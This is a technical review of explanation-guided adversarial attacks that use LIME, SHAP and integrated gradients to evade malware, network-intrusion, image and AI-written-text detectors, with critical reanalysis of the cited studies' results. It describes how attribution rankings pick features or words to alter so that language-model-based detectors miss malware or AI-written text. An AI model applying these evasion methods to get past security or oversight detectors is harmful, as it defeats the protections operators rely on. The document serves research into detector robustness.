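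### The attack loop and its design choices

An explanation-guided attack computes attributions, uses them to choose features, changes those features, queries the detector, and repeats if necessary. The attacker still has several choices to make, including what to replace each chosen feature with. Attributions compare a feature's current value with a blank or baseline value, but an attacker usually has to insert something else. A synonym for a word that triggers the detector may trigger it just as strongly. An attack may therefore fail because the replacements were poor, even though it chose the right features.

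An attacker who wants to lower the score should normally start with the features that have positive attributions. Amich and Eshete changed every feature with a positive attribution, however small, and no others. Some of these changes still worked against the attack, which the researchers blamed on the limited accuracy and stability of LIME and SHAP. When they ran SHAP 100 times on the same image, the values differed by about 1% on average.

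Some researchers instead rank features by the absolute size of their attributions. Mohammadi, Giachanou and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explainability-Based Token Replacement on LLM-Generated Text* to find the words that most influenced a detector of AI-written text in either direction. This is reasonable for finding influential words but risky for choosing which ones to replace. If a spelling mistake has an attribution of −0.3 and "moreover" has +0.2, the mistake ranks first, and correcting it would probably make the essay look more machine-written.

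Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein argue in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (2026) that changing only the positive features may not be enough for images. Neighbouring pixels carry overlapping information, so erasing a region can leave a gap in the same shape, which the network may still recognise. They propose weakening the pixels that support the current class and strengthening those that oppose it. Their published formula instead selects pixels by the absolute size of their SHAP values and moves very bright and very dark ones towards the middle of the brightness range, whatever the sign of the SHAP value.

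The attacker can rank features separately for each input or once for a whole dataset. A single ranking saves computing because it needs no new explanation for each input, but it describes an average. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that features that matter globally may not matter for one input, and vice versa. In the invented nine-feature detector, each feature is missing from a fifth of all malware, so an attack that always starts with the same feature would waste its first step on those files.

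Attributions also become outdated as the attack proceeds. Suppose the score is *x*₁*x*₂ + 0.4*x*₃ and the attacker may remove two features. The attributions are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, so an attack that computes them only once removes *x*₁ and *x*₂ and leaves a score of 0.4. Removing *x*₂ has no effect because removing *x*₁ already reduced their product to 0. If the attack recomputes the attributions after removing *x*₁, the attribution of *x*₂ is 0, so it removes *x*₃ instead and brings the score to 0.

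At 5,000 queries per explanation, recomputing a LIME explanation in each of ten rounds would take 50,000 queries for one input. To limit the number of queries, Wheeler and colleagues replaced every function call that had a positive attribution in a single round, and recomputed the explanation only if the detector still flagged the sequence. This needs few rounds but may change far more calls than necessary.

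The detector may also read smaller units than an attacker can change. Language models split words and function names into fragments called tokens, and each token gets its own attribution. Wheeler and colleagues added up the token attributions to get a total for each function call. If the tokens in a name have attributions of +0.30, −0.25 and −0.10, the total is −0.05 and the attack leaves the call alone, even though one token raised the detector's score. In some programs no call had a positive total, so the attack stopped and the researchers counted it as a failure.

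When an attacker cannot see a detector's internals, running LIME or SHAP on it takes many queries, which its operator may limit or notice. Computing the attributions on a substitute detector avoids most of those queries and also lets the attacker use integrated gradients. But the attack then depends on the two detectors relying on similar features and on the attributions being faithful to the substitute.

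### Gradient attacks and the saliency map

Gradient attacks begin from a different question: which small change to the whole input would make the detector most wrong? They use a loss *L*, a number that grows as the detector's output moves away from the correct label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes

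*x*′ = *x* + ε × sign(∇*L*(*x*)).

The gradient ∇*L*(*x*) gives the rate at which the loss changes with each input value. FGSM uses only the signs of these rates and moves every value by the full limit ε in the direction that raises the loss. This is the best possible change if the loss is a linear function of the input, and also for logistic regression, a classifier that passes a weighted sum through a fixed curve. For a neural network it is an approximation, since the gradient may change between *x* and *x*′.

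Projected gradient descent (PGD) corrects for this by taking smaller steps and recalculating the gradient after each:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π[*x*ₜ + *s* × sign(∇*L*(*x*ₜ))].

Here *s* is the step size, and Π moves the result back to the nearest permitted input if the step went too far. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, though they could not exclude rare, isolated points with a much higher loss. Their experiments allowed small changes to every pixel, so the results offer little guidance about replacing a few words.

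The saliency-map attack is closer to an explanation-guided one, because it selects a few features and changes them strongly. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, took saliency maps, which other researchers had used to visualise what a network responds to, and redesigned them for attack. For a target class *t*, let *A*ᵢ be the slope of that class's output with respect to feature *i*, and *B*ᵢ the sum of the slopes of all the other classes' outputs. If the attack increases features, the score of feature *i* is

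*S*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ × |*B*ᵢ| if *A*ᵢ is positive and *B*ᵢ is negative, and 0 otherwise.

A high score means increasing the feature raises the network's output for the target class and lowers its outputs for the others. The attack changes the highest-scoring feature, recomputes the slopes, and repeats this until the network outputs the target class or the attack reaches its limit on changed features.

On handwritten digits, few single pixels had both a positive slope for the target class and a negative slope for the others, so Papernot and colleagues scored pairs. In their example, one pixel has slopes of 5 for the target class and +0.1 for the others, and a second has −0.5 and −6. Neither pixel meets both conditions alone, but their summed slopes, 4.5 and −5.9, do. The attack turned a digit into a chosen other digit 97.1% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784.

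The formula is simpler for a detector whose two outputs, malicious and harmless, always add up to 1. Raising one output lowers the other by the same amount, so *B*ᵢ = −*A*ᵢ, and the score of a feature that pushes towards harmless is the square of its slope. The attack therefore ranks these features by how steeply the outputs change with them at the current input.

That slope can differ greatly from an attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a function that rises with *x* until *x* = 1 and then stays flat at 1. At *x* = 2 the slope is 0, so it doesn't show a gradient attack which way to change *x*. Integrated gradients, with a baseline of 0, gives *x* an attribution of 1, which is how far the output falls if the attacker removes the feature by setting *x* to 0.

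| Method | Information used | What it changes | What it tries to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Gradient of the loss at the original input | Every value, by the same amount | Highest loss, on a straight-line approximation |
| PGD | Gradient of the loss after every step | Every value, within the limit | Highest loss that repeated steps can reach |
| Saliency map | Slopes of the class outputs, updated after every change | A few features, strongly | The target class with few changed features |
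| Explanation-guided | Each feature's share of the score | Features selected by attribution | A lower score, with no direct search for the best set |

Attributions suit words and function calls because these can't change by a small amount. A program either calls a function or doesn't. A gradient attack can slightly move the embedding of a word such as "moreover", but the new point usually doesn't correspond to any word, and the nearest word may still be the original. An attribution estimates how much the score depends on the whole word, which is what the attacker will replace.

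An attacker can also rank the words in such inputs without attributions. One way is to use slopes, as the saliency-map attack does for pixels. Another is to delete each word in turn and measure how far the score falls, which takes 100 queries for a text of 100 words, compared with thousands for LIME. Deleting one word at a time misses words that can substitute for each other, as in the example of the maximum. A Shapley value accounts for combinations of features but may rank the wrong feature first.

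## What happened when two almost equally accurate malware detectors were attacked?

Wheeler and colleagues ran an attack guided by integrated gradients against two malware detectors whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. In its most successful setting, the attack got 91% of the malicious samples past one detector but only 70% past the other.

Both detectors use Graphene, a design the team had published earlier. A tool extracts a map of which functions in a Windows program call which others. The software follows each chain of calls in this map to its end before returning to the last fork, and lists the function names in that order. RoBERTa, a neural network already trained on ordinary language, then processes 16 of these calls as if they were a short text. The researchers trained it further to tell malicious programs from harmless ones.

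The two detectors differ in their training data. The small dataset has 2,900 harmless files, mostly from the system directories of a Windows 10 installation, and 6,679 malicious ones, mostly from the sample-sharing site Malware Bazaar. The large dataset adds files from a much bigger public collection to these, for a total of 54,154 harmless and 94,123 malicious files. The researchers trained on 80% of each dataset and kept the rest for evaluation.

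They then ran the white-box attack on 2,500 randomly selected malicious samples for each detector. In each round, the attack replaced every function that had a positive attribution with a randomly generated name, as if the program had moved that function's code to an external library. It stopped as soon as the detector labelled the sequence harmless. The researchers set the limit at one, two, three or five rounds and ran three trials for each limit. The table gives the average over the three trials with three rounds:

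| | Small dataset | Large dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.35% | 94.69% |
| False positive rate | 3.57% | 3.63% |
| Attack success, all attacked samples | 91.44% | 69.88% |
| Attack success, leaving out samples with nothing to change | 99.37% | 96.95% |

The small-dataset detector was slightly better by both measures on unaltered files. An operator comparing only those figures would have had little reason to prefer either detector and might have picked the one that was easier to evade.

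### Samples with nothing to change

The two success rates differ because the attack had nothing to replace in samples without a positively attributed function, which the researchers recorded as failures. Their overall rate divides the successes by all attacked samples. Their adjusted rate leaves out the samples that had nothing to change, so

overall rate = share of samples with something to change × adjusted rate.

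On the small dataset, an average of 2,300 of the 2,500 samples (92%) had something to change, and multiplying that share by 99.4% gives the overall rate of about 91%. On the large dataset, the average was 1,804 (72%), and multiplying by 97% gives about 70%.

Most of the difference between the detectors at three rounds therefore comes from samples that the attack never altered. If the attack had also been able to alter 92% of the large-dataset samples, and the adjusted rate had stayed at 97%, the overall rate would have been about 89%, and the gap between the detectors would have shrunk by about 19 of its 21.6 percentage points. At one round and at five, the gap would have shrunk by only a little over half, because the attack also failed more often on the large-dataset samples that it did alter.

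Wheeler and colleagues suggest that the samples with nothing to change contained name fragments that strongly raised the score, but that other fragments of the same names cancelled them out. This can't be the whole explanation, because with integrated gradients a sample's attributions add up to its score minus the score of the blank baseline input. Grouping the fragments into functions doesn't change that total. So if a sample scores higher than the baseline, at least one function must have a positive attribution, unless the calculation is inaccurate or the positive amounts belong to fragments outside any function name.

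Many of these samples therefore probably scored no higher than the blank input. This is plausible because a detector that learned mostly from malware may treat a blank input as malicious too. The larger number of such samples on the large dataset may reflect how that detector scores a blank input rather than how hard its malware is to disguise. An attacker who used a different baseline or ranked functions differently might have found something to change in these samples.

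It is also not quite clear which samples the adjusted rate leaves out. Wheeler and colleagues describe them as having no positively attributed functions, which suggests one check at the start, but their pseudocode repeats the check in every round. If they also left out samples that ran out of such functions later, they removed some genuine failures, which would push the adjusted rate towards 100%.

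The paper's conclusion gives success rates close to 100% for the small dataset and 94% for the large one. The 94% matches none of the averages for the large dataset, but it lies within the adjusted rate's range of 85% to 97%. The highest average overall rate on that dataset is 69.88%, and the researchers say the overall rate is probably closer to what an attacker would achieve in practice. A reader who saw only the conclusion would think the two detectors were almost equally easy to evade.

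### How much malware would the detectors still catch?

One can estimate each detector's detection rate *D* from its accuracy, its false positive rate *F* and the malicious share *p* of the test files, by rearranging the formula for accuracy:

*D* = [accuracy − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *F*)] / *p*.

If the test files have the same mix as the whole dataset, *p* is 69.7% for the small dataset and 63.5% for the large one. The detection rates on unaltered files are then about 94.9% and 93.7%. If the overall success rate at three rounds applies to the malware that each detector had flagged, the share still caught under attack is

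small dataset: 94.9% × (1 − 0.9144) = 8.1%

large dataset: 93.7% × (1 − 0.6988) = 28.2%.

These percentages are estimates, not results from the paper. If they are right, the large-dataset detector would still catch about 3.5 times the share of malware that the small-dataset detector would. If an attacker altered every malicious file in the test sets but no harmless ones, accuracy would fall to about 35% on the small dataset and 53% on the large one, and most of the remaining correct verdicts would be on harmless files.

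The estimate assumes that the detectors had flagged all 2,500 samples before the attack, which is unclear from the paper. The text mentions only that the researchers chose malicious samples at random. But the pseudocode selects a malicious sample with the same expression it uses to check the detector's verdict after a change, which suggests that the researchers attacked only flagged samples.

Suppose instead that the researchers also attacked malware that the detectors already missed. If every recorded failure was a sample that the detector still caught, the share still caught was 8.6% for one detector and 30.1% for the other. These are the highest possible values. The lowest come from assuming that the attack had nothing to change in any of the malware missed from the start, and that the researchers recorded all of it as failures even though it was getting through. Subtracting it leaves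 3.4% and 23.8%. The two detectors' ranges don't overlap, so the difference between them doesn't depend on how many of the recorded failures were samples they had already missed.

Another problem is that the attack success rates and the accuracy figures come from different files. The pseudocode draws the attacked samples from the training set, though it may not be a reliable guide, because it mistakenly ends the whole run once the number of attacked samples reaches the limit on rounds. But on the small dataset, only about 1,336 malicious files, a fifth of the 6,679, were held out of training. The researchers attacked 2,500 samples, so at least 1,164 must have come from the training data, unless they attacked the same file more than once.

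Detectors are often more confident about files they were trained on, which could make those files harder to disguise. The success rate on new malware might therefore be higher than the one in the table. The large dataset had about 18,800 malicious files outside the training set, more than enough for the attack, so the two sets of attacked samples may differ in whether they include training files.

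The results also don't show how much the attributions contributed to the attack's success. The attack limited the number of rounds but not the number of functions replaced, so it could in principle replace all 16 in the first round. Wheeler and colleagues did not run a control that replaced the same number of functions chosen at random. Some attacks may therefore have succeeded because they filled the sequence with names the detector had never seen, regardless of which functions those names replaced. The 8% and 28% are estimates for altered sequences, not for working programs.

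### More rounds and variation between trials

Wheeler and colleagues expected the attack to improve with more rounds, and up to three rounds it did. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends checking this, because a repeated attack that does worse than a single-step one has probably gone wrong. The table gives the average over three trials, with the median in brackets:

| Maximum rounds | Small dataset, overall rate | Large dataset, overall rate | Small dataset, adjusted rate | Large dataset, adjusted rate |
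|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.72% (87.88%) | 61.51% (61.20%) | 97.24% (96.61%) | 85.40% (86.86%) |
| 2 | 88.52% (90.40%) | 65.53% (64.40%) | 93.81% (97.50%) | 95.34% (95.80%) |
| 3 | 91.44% (90.04%) | 69.88% (69.76%) | 99.37% (99.77%) | 96.95% (97.00%) |
| 5 | 90.81% (90.60%) | 67.36% (70.96%) | 99.65% (99.74%) | 88.21% (88.23%) |

On the large dataset, the average overall rate fell from 69.88% with three rounds to 67.36% with five, although the median rose from 69.76% to 70.96%. Wheeler and colleagues take the lower average as a sign that further changes may eventually work against the attacker. But the attack stops as soon as it succeeds, so if the detector, samples and randomly generated names were the same, a five-round attack would keep every success from the first three rounds and could only add more. Something else must have differed between the trials.

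The averages and medians show that the rates varied widely between trials. Three trials averaged 67.36%, with a median of 70.96%. The highest rate was at least equal to the median, so the lowest was at most 60.2%. The researchers mention a rate as low as 53% on the large dataset at one round, so the highest of those three trials must have been about 70%.

The random choice of samples can't easily explain differences that large. With 2,500 samples and a success rate near 70%, it should move the result by less than two points in 19 trials out of 20. The number of samples with something to change also varied. At five rounds on the large dataset, it was at most 1,671 in one trial and at least 2,031 in two others. The researchers generated the altered samples directly after training, so they may have trained a new detector for each trial, and some of those detectors may have been easier to evade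 than others.

A simpler design would have avoided the puzzle about rounds. The researchers could have run one five-round attack, recorded the round in which each sample evaded the detector, and calculated the success rates for one, two, three and five rounds from that run. Any increase would then have come from the additional rounds, though some of it might still have been luck, since a randomly generated name can receive a positive attribution and be replaced with another random name in the next round.

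### Did the larger dataset cause the difference?

Two detectors trained on the same data can differ widely in robustness by chance. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits. The networks differed only in the random seed, the number that determines their starting weights and other random choices in training. The researchers then measured each network's certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a program can prove that no change within the budget alters the label.

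The ten networks had an average accuracy of 99.47%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At one budget, their certified robustness averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On a second task, recognising frost in photographs of Mars, the standard deviations were 0.198 points for accuracy and up to 11.8 points for certified robustness.

Some of this contrast comes from the design. Le and Cao stopped training each network once it reached a set accuracy, which kept the accuracies close together. They tested only 100 images per network and avoided budgets at which the proofs nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. A failed proof also doesn't mean that an attack exists, because the program timed out after five minutes. Still, the result means that comparing one detector from each dataset would not be enough to attribute a gap of 21.6 points to the data.

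Wheeler and colleagues may have trained more than one detector on each dataset. The attack did better on the small dataset at every limit on rounds, by about 20 to 27 points in both averages and medians. Chance in training is unlikely to explain the whole gap if they trained a new detector for each of the 12 trials per dataset, but it remains a serious possibility if they reused one detector per dataset.

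The researchers also attacked the two detectors mostly on different malware. Files from the small dataset make up only about 7% of the malware in the large one, so a random sample of 2,500 would include fewer than 200 of them. The malware in the large dataset might be harder to disguise in this way, whichever detector is used.

The team may also have ended up with an attack better suited to the small-dataset detector, because they tried out different versions, including different ways of replacing function names, on the small dataset before moving to the large one. A version developed against the large-dataset detector might have narrowed the gap.

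The two accuracy figures may also be close partly because of where the harmless test files came from. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) warns that researchers who take their harmless files from a Windows installation may greatly overestimate a detector's accuracy, because it can learn to classify everything that doesn't come from Microsoft as malware. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (2017), the paper that introduced MalConv, reports the same problem. The small-dataset detector's 95.35% accuracy might therefore fall on harmless software from other companies.

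*Mal2GCN* (2021), a paper on another malware detector, adds that such detectors are easier to evade, since an attacker can make malware look harmless by adding text associated with Windows. This doesn't explain Wheeler and colleagues' results very well, because their attack inserted random names, which look nothing like Microsoft's. A detector that treated everything unfamiliar as malware should have been harder to fool with such names, yet the attack succeeded more often on the small dataset.

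The function names in the small dataset point to another possible weakness. Six functions from Microsoft's C runtime library, which supplies routine operations to many programs, each appear between 2,273 and 2,282 times. These similar counts suggest that the calls occur together, perhaps in start-up code that a compiler adds automatically. An unnamed function at one memory address appears 1,781 times. Wheeler and colleagues think it could come from a single malware family, but they haven't confirmed this. If the detector learned to recognise such an address rather than anything the program does, replacing the name would remove the evidence without changing the harmful behaviour. The researchers list common names only for the small dataset, so it is unclear whether the other detector had fewer such shortcuts.

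The large dataset of Wheeler and colleagues contains only part of the public collection it comes from. Marais, Quertier and Morucci (2022), in *AI-based Malware and Ransomware Detection Models*, count 114,737 malicious and 86,812 harmless files in the collection, and *HilEnT* (2026), which tests an image-based detector on a sample of it, gives the same numbers. Without the files from the small dataset, the large dataset has 87,444 malicious and 51,254 harmless files, about 76% of the collection's malware but only 59% of its harmless files. If the missing files were unusual, for example because the software failed to extract their function calls, both the accuracy and the attack results apply to a selected part of the collection.

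An accuracy of 94.69% is also not especially high for this collection. Three of the detectors that Marais and colleagues trained on it reached between 99.0% and 99.3%, using 2,381 features per file. A fourth, which read each file as a small greyscale image, reached 94.6% and missed 13% of the malware in a separate collection, even though nobody had altered those files to evade it. Wheeler and colleagues used a different selection of files, so the comparison is rough, but their detector may have lost accuracy by reading only 16 function calls. Their results don't show how the more accurate detectors would fare under a similar attack.

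Researchers could test whether more data makes this kind of detector harder to evade by drawing random training sets of different sizes from the same collection and training several detectors on each. They would then need to attack all the detectors using the same malware, none of it used in training.

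## Do explanation-guided attacks find more than random or standard ones?

Wheeler and colleagues ran no random control, so we can't tell from their results how much the attributions contributed and how much was due to the detectors being fragile. A random control is the same attack with the same perturbation budget, but with the features to change chosen at random. If it works as well as the guided attack, the attributions added nothing.

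Suppose malicious files have 20 features that an attacker can remove, and the budget allows one removal. One detector relies on a single feature, like detector A in the earlier example. An attacker who follows the attributions removes that feature and always succeeds, while one who picks at random succeeds 5% of the time. A second detector flags only exact copies of known malware, so removing any feature evades it. The guided attack always succeeds against both detectors, but the explanation helps only against the first.

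More generally, suppose that changing any one of *m* features out of *M* is enough to evade the detector, and that the attacker tries *k* different features, one at a time. A random choice then succeeds with probability

1 − C(*M* − *m*, *k*) / C(*M*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. A random attack can do well because the detector has many weak points or because the attacker gets many tries. The control is only informative if both attacks get the same number of tries.

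### One field in one packet

Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues (2026) ran a random control against an intrusion detector in *When Explanations Help Attackers*. The detector classifies flows, each made up of the packets that two programs exchange over one connection. It reads six numbers from each of the first ten packets: length, time since the previous packet, direction, TCP window size (how much data the packet's sender is ready to receive), TCP flags and time-to-live (TTL), a counter that every router lowers by one so that a misrouted packet doesn't circulate forever.

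The researchers trained the detector, a neural network, on traffic from a virtual test network. Its F1 score was 99.96%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision (the share of alarms that are correct).

They then computed SHAP values for 100 malicious flows that the detector had flagged and took the median for each of the 60 numbers. TTL accounted for more than 40% of the total attribution in every type of intrusion, and the TTL of the fourth packet ranked first. The guided attack tried the three top-ranked numbers in turn, raising or lowering each in whole steps until the verdict flipped or the value reached its limit. Each altered flow differed from the original in only one number.

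The researchers tested whether the ranking held for other traffic by altering 100 malicious flows they hadn't used for the explanations. Changing the fourth packet's TTL got 94 of them past the detector. Changing the numbers ranked second and third didn't get any of the other six through.

The random attack changed up to three of the 60 numbers in each malicious flow, one at a time, and stopped at the first success. It evaded the detector on 54% of flows, even though the detector had a nearly perfect F1 score. Finding this weakness therefore didn't require an explanation method. SHAP seems to account for the remaining 40 percentage points, but the two attacks weren't fully matched.

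The 54% comes from the 100 flows used for the explanations, but the 94% comes from the other 100. On the explained flows, changing the fourth packet's TTL worked every time, so the gap there was 46 percentage points.

The guided attack also had far more queries. It could try every permitted value of a number, while the random attack changed each number only once. The verdict flipped only after the TTL rose well above 128. If a packet started at 64, a common default, raising the TTL that far in steps of one took more than 64 queries. A random attack could have tried all 60 numbers with that many queries.

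Mangiacapre and colleagues also report how often the random attack worked for each field and packet:

| Field | Packets where every change worked | Packets where some changes worked |
|---|---|---|
| TTL | 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 6 (66%), 8 (60%) |
| TCP flags | 4, 5, 7, 8 | 3 (10%), 6 (75%) |
| Window size | 2, 4 | 3 (75%), 5 (50%), 6 (33%) |
| Length, timing, direction | none | none |

These percentages are rough, because at most 300 changes were spread over 60 numbers, an average of five or fewer each. Still, they show where the 54% came from. For 11 of the 60 numbers, every change worked, and putting *M* = 60, *m* = 11 and *k* = 3 into the formula gives 46%. Including the numbers that worked some of the time raises the estimate to about 57%. The measured 54% lies between the two, as expected, since all these figures come from the same runs.

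By the same calculation, a single random pick would have succeeded about 24% of the time, compared with 94% for SHAP's first choice. With 12 picks, the random attack would have reached about 93%. SHAP therefore saved the attacker up to about a dozen tries, but it didn't reveal a weakness that random changes would have missed.

A random attack's success also depends on which features it can choose from. Half of the 60 numbers were lengths, times and directions, and changing those never changed a verdict. Some picks may also have fallen on packets that didn't exist, because the researchers padded short flows with zeros. If the random attack had picked only from the TTL, flags and window size of the first eight packets, three tries would have succeeded about 94% of the time, the same as the guided attack. Choosing those features takes hindsight, but an attacker who knows network protocols might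 make a similar guess.

SHAP's ranking was also a poor guide to the other weak points. It placed the direction of the second packet among the most important numbers, but changing a direction never worked. Changing the flags worked every time in four different packets, although SHAP gave them little importance. One likely reason is that a direction has only two possible values, while the flags field has many.

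A developer might have found the same field without SHAP by tabulating the two classes before training. The fourth packet's TTL was usually 128 in benign traffic and never 128 in malicious traffic. But the table wouldn't have shown how far to change the TTL, since the detector still flagged malicious flows with values only slightly above 128. Mangiacapre and colleagues think the other features compensated for small changes.

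### Replacing words in AI-written text

Mohammadi and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and random word choice on 120 AI-written texts in English and Dutch, including news articles, reviews and tweets. They tested five detectors. One applied XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, to word frequencies. Three were the language models BERT, DistilBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, and the fifth was an ensemble that combined the outputs of six such models.

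In the version of the attack that worked best, the researchers replaced each chosen word with a similar one that was common in human writing. They found these replacements with a model that places words used in similar contexts close together. To check how much each text had changed, they used BLEU, a score based on the word sequences that two texts share, where 1 means the texts are identical. The table gives the share of the 120 texts whose label flipped from AI to human:

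| Detector | Accuracy before | LIME (BLEU 0.84) | Random (BLEU 0.84) | SHAP (BLEU 0.93) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 80% | 65.0% | 12.5% | 14.2% |
| BERT | 75% | 25.8% | 16.7% | 5.8% |
| DistilBERT | 77% | 26.7% | 18.3% | 7.5% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 54% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Ensemble | 83% | 27.5% | 16.7% | 6.7% |

LIME and random choice had the same BLEU score, so their results are the easiest to compare. Against XGBoost, LIME flipped 78 texts and random choice flipped 15, a difference too large to be luck. Against the ensemble, LIME flipped 33 and random choice flipped 20, so about 60% of LIME's success there could be due to the ensemble's sensitivity to word replacement in general. The differences for BERT and DistilBERT were only 11 and 10 texts, and Mohammadi and colleagues ran no significance tests.

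Two attacks with equal BLEU scores may also differ in how much they change the meaning. Replacing "the" can lower BLEU as much as replacing "economy", but it usually changes the meaning less. If the LIME-guided attack replaced more of the words that carry the meaning, it may have changed the texts more for a reader than the random attack did.

It is unclear why LIME worked so much better against XGBoost than against the other detectors. The researchers give one BLEU score for each combination of word choice and replacement method, which suggests that all five detectors received the same rewritten texts. If so, the explanations probably came from one detector, and the other four results measure transfer. The abstract says the researchers explained the ensemble, but then it is odd that XGBoost lost more than twice as many texts as the ensemble. If they explained XGBoost instead, LIME might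 have done better against the language networks with explanations of those networks.

LIME's advantage over random choice also depended on how the replacement words were chosen. When each new word had to be the same part of speech as the old one, LIME flipped XGBoost's classification of 38.3% of texts, and random choice flipped 8.3%. For the ensemble, the rates were 15.8% and 11.7%. When the researchers instead asked the language model GPT-4o-mini for a more human-like word, XGBoost's F1 score fell from 0.81 to 0.57 with LIME and to 0.74 with random choice. For each of the other detectors, the two methods' F1 scores differed by at most 0.02. The researchers warn that a language model may reintroduce typical AI phrasing, so it might have undone some of the benefit of picking the right words to replace.

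SHAP did worse than random choice against four of the five detectors with human-like replacements, and against all five with the part-of-speech rule. This contradicts the paper's statement that replacements guided by SHAP or LIME often reduce detection more than random ones. Its figures support that mainly for LIME. But SHAP also changed the texts less, with a BLEU score of 0.93 instead of 0.84. It may have done worse because it chose worse words or because it replaced fewer of them, and the paper doesn't report how many words each method replaced.

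A random attack with the part-of-speech rule changed the text about as much as SHAP did without it, so the two can be roughly compared. The random attack had a BLEU score of 0.90. SHAP flipped more texts for XGBoost (17, compared with 10 for the random attack), but fewer for the ensemble (8, compared with 14) and BERT (7, compared with 17). Since the replacement rules differed, this doesn't prove that SHAP is worse than chance, but it suggests that the smaller number of changes may not fully explain SHAP's poor results. Ranking words by the size of their attributions, regardless of sign, may also have contributed.

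XLM-RoBERTa had the lowest flip rates, but it was the worst detector. Its accuracy was 54% on a test set with equal numbers of human and AI texts, so its detection rate was only 8 points higher than its false positive rate. On news articles, it had a detection rate of 100%, but its accuracy was no higher than its precision in either language. That can only happen if it flagged every human article too.

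A detector that flags every text as AI can't be evaded, because no change will make it label a text as human. Mohammadi and colleagues describe XLM-RoBERTa as relatively robust, but later explain that its tendency to predict AI keeps its flip rates artificially low. Anyone comparing flip rates therefore also needs each detector's false positive rate.

The paper also concludes that the ensemble is harder to fool than a single detector. But when the attack used LIME and human-like replacements, the ensemble's accuracy fell slightly more than BERT's or DistilBERT's. It still had the highest accuracy after the attack, 69% compared with 62% and 65%, but it had started 6 to 8 points ahead.

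### Comparisons with standard attacks

An attack that chooses features at random is easy to beat. Comparing an explanation-guided attack with a standard one is a harder test, but it is difficult to give the two the same budget because standard attacks often change every feature slightly, while guided ones change a few features a lot.

Mollard and colleagues compared their SHAP attack with a version of FGSM that takes several small steps, using four ordinary image classifiers. The limit in the table is the largest change that FGSM could make to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1:

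| Images | Accuracy before | FGSM limit | Misclassified with FGSM | Misclassified with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 99.5% | 0.2 | 52% | 73% |
| Cats and dogs | 98% | 0.01 | 98% | 89% |
| Handwritten digits | 99% | 0.2 | 34% | 60% |
| Human faces | 97% | 0.2 | 69% | 98% |

The SHAP attack did better on three of the four datasets, but the two attacks' budgets aren't comparable. The SHAP attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change a pixel. It multiplies each selected pixel's SHAP value by a strength setting (50 for the animal faces) and changes the pixel by the result. Mollard and colleagues adjusted both attacks by eye until the changes were barely noticeable or, for the digits, equally noticeable.

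They suggest starting with a strength of 1/(20σ) and altering only pixels whose SHAP value is at least two standard deviations (2σ) from zero. The smallest change to any altered pixel is then 2σ / (20σ) = 0.1. A pixel whose SHAP value is six standard deviations from zero changes by 0.3, which is more than FGSM's limit on any of the datasets. A cap of 0.2 on the largest change would therefore restrict the SHAP attack, while a cap on the number of altered pixels would restrict FGSM.

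FGSM's results also look suspiciously weak. Its limit of 0.2 equals 51/255, more than three times the 16/255 that Eddoubi and colleagues used to reduce the AUROC of seven fake-image detectors to almost zero. On the cats and dogs, FGSM fooled the classifier 98% of the time with a limit 20 times smaller. Mollard and colleagues blame gradient masking, where a network's gradients no longer show which change would fool it, and report that some FGSM attacks made the classifier more confident. So their experiments may show that SHAP still works on some networks whose gradients are uninformative, but they don't show that it is generally stronger.

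They ran no random control either. Their published formula in effect lowers the contrast in selected places, so changing randomly selected bright and dark pixels by the same sizes would show how much of the effect depended on SHAP's selection.

Chung and Han (2026), in *A DeepSHAP-based Adversarial Attack on Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, combined the two approaches. They used DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, to rank the features of network traffic, and then applied PGD only to the most influential ones. In the earlier notation, each step becomes

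*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π[*x*ₜ + *s* × *m* × sign(∇*L*(*x*ₜ))]

where the mask *m* is 1 for the selected features and 0 for all others. SHAP determines which features change, and the gradient determines the direction.

The attack's success rates are reportedly competitive with those of FGSM and ordinary PGD. With the same limit on each feature, a mask can't make the best possible attack stronger, because ordinary PGD can make every change that masked PGD can. If masked PGD did better in an experiment, ordinary PGD must have missed a successful change that it could have made.

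The mask can reduce the number of altered features and make the attack harder to notice. Chung and Han tested this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal traffic usually reconstructs unusual traffic badly, so a large reconstruction error can reveal an attack. The masked attack caused smaller errors, but changing fewer features may have this effect regardless of which ones are changed. Testing a random mask of the same size would show whether DeepSHAP's choice of features mattered.

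Siqueira, Lui and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal but Lethal*, compared a SHAP-guided attack with HopSkipJump, a standard attack that needs only the detector's classifications and may alter every feature. Their detector used XGBoost and about 40 features of the network traffic and the patient's vital signs to find two types of intrusion in a simulated medical monitoring system. They adapted the guided attack from a method by Okada and colleagues, who had reported evasion rates of 95.7% to 100% but no comparison with a standard attack.

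The guided attack shifted a single feature by the same amount in every malicious sample. For intrusions that altered medical data, the researchers chose a measure of how much data the sender transmits. Once the shift reached about a third of that feature's standard deviation, the detector missed all 196 samples. It also missed all 196 when they were altered by HopSkipJump. For spoofing, in which the attacker impersonates another device, the guided attack changed the sender's port number and had a reported evasion rate of 93%, compared with 100% for HopSkipJump.

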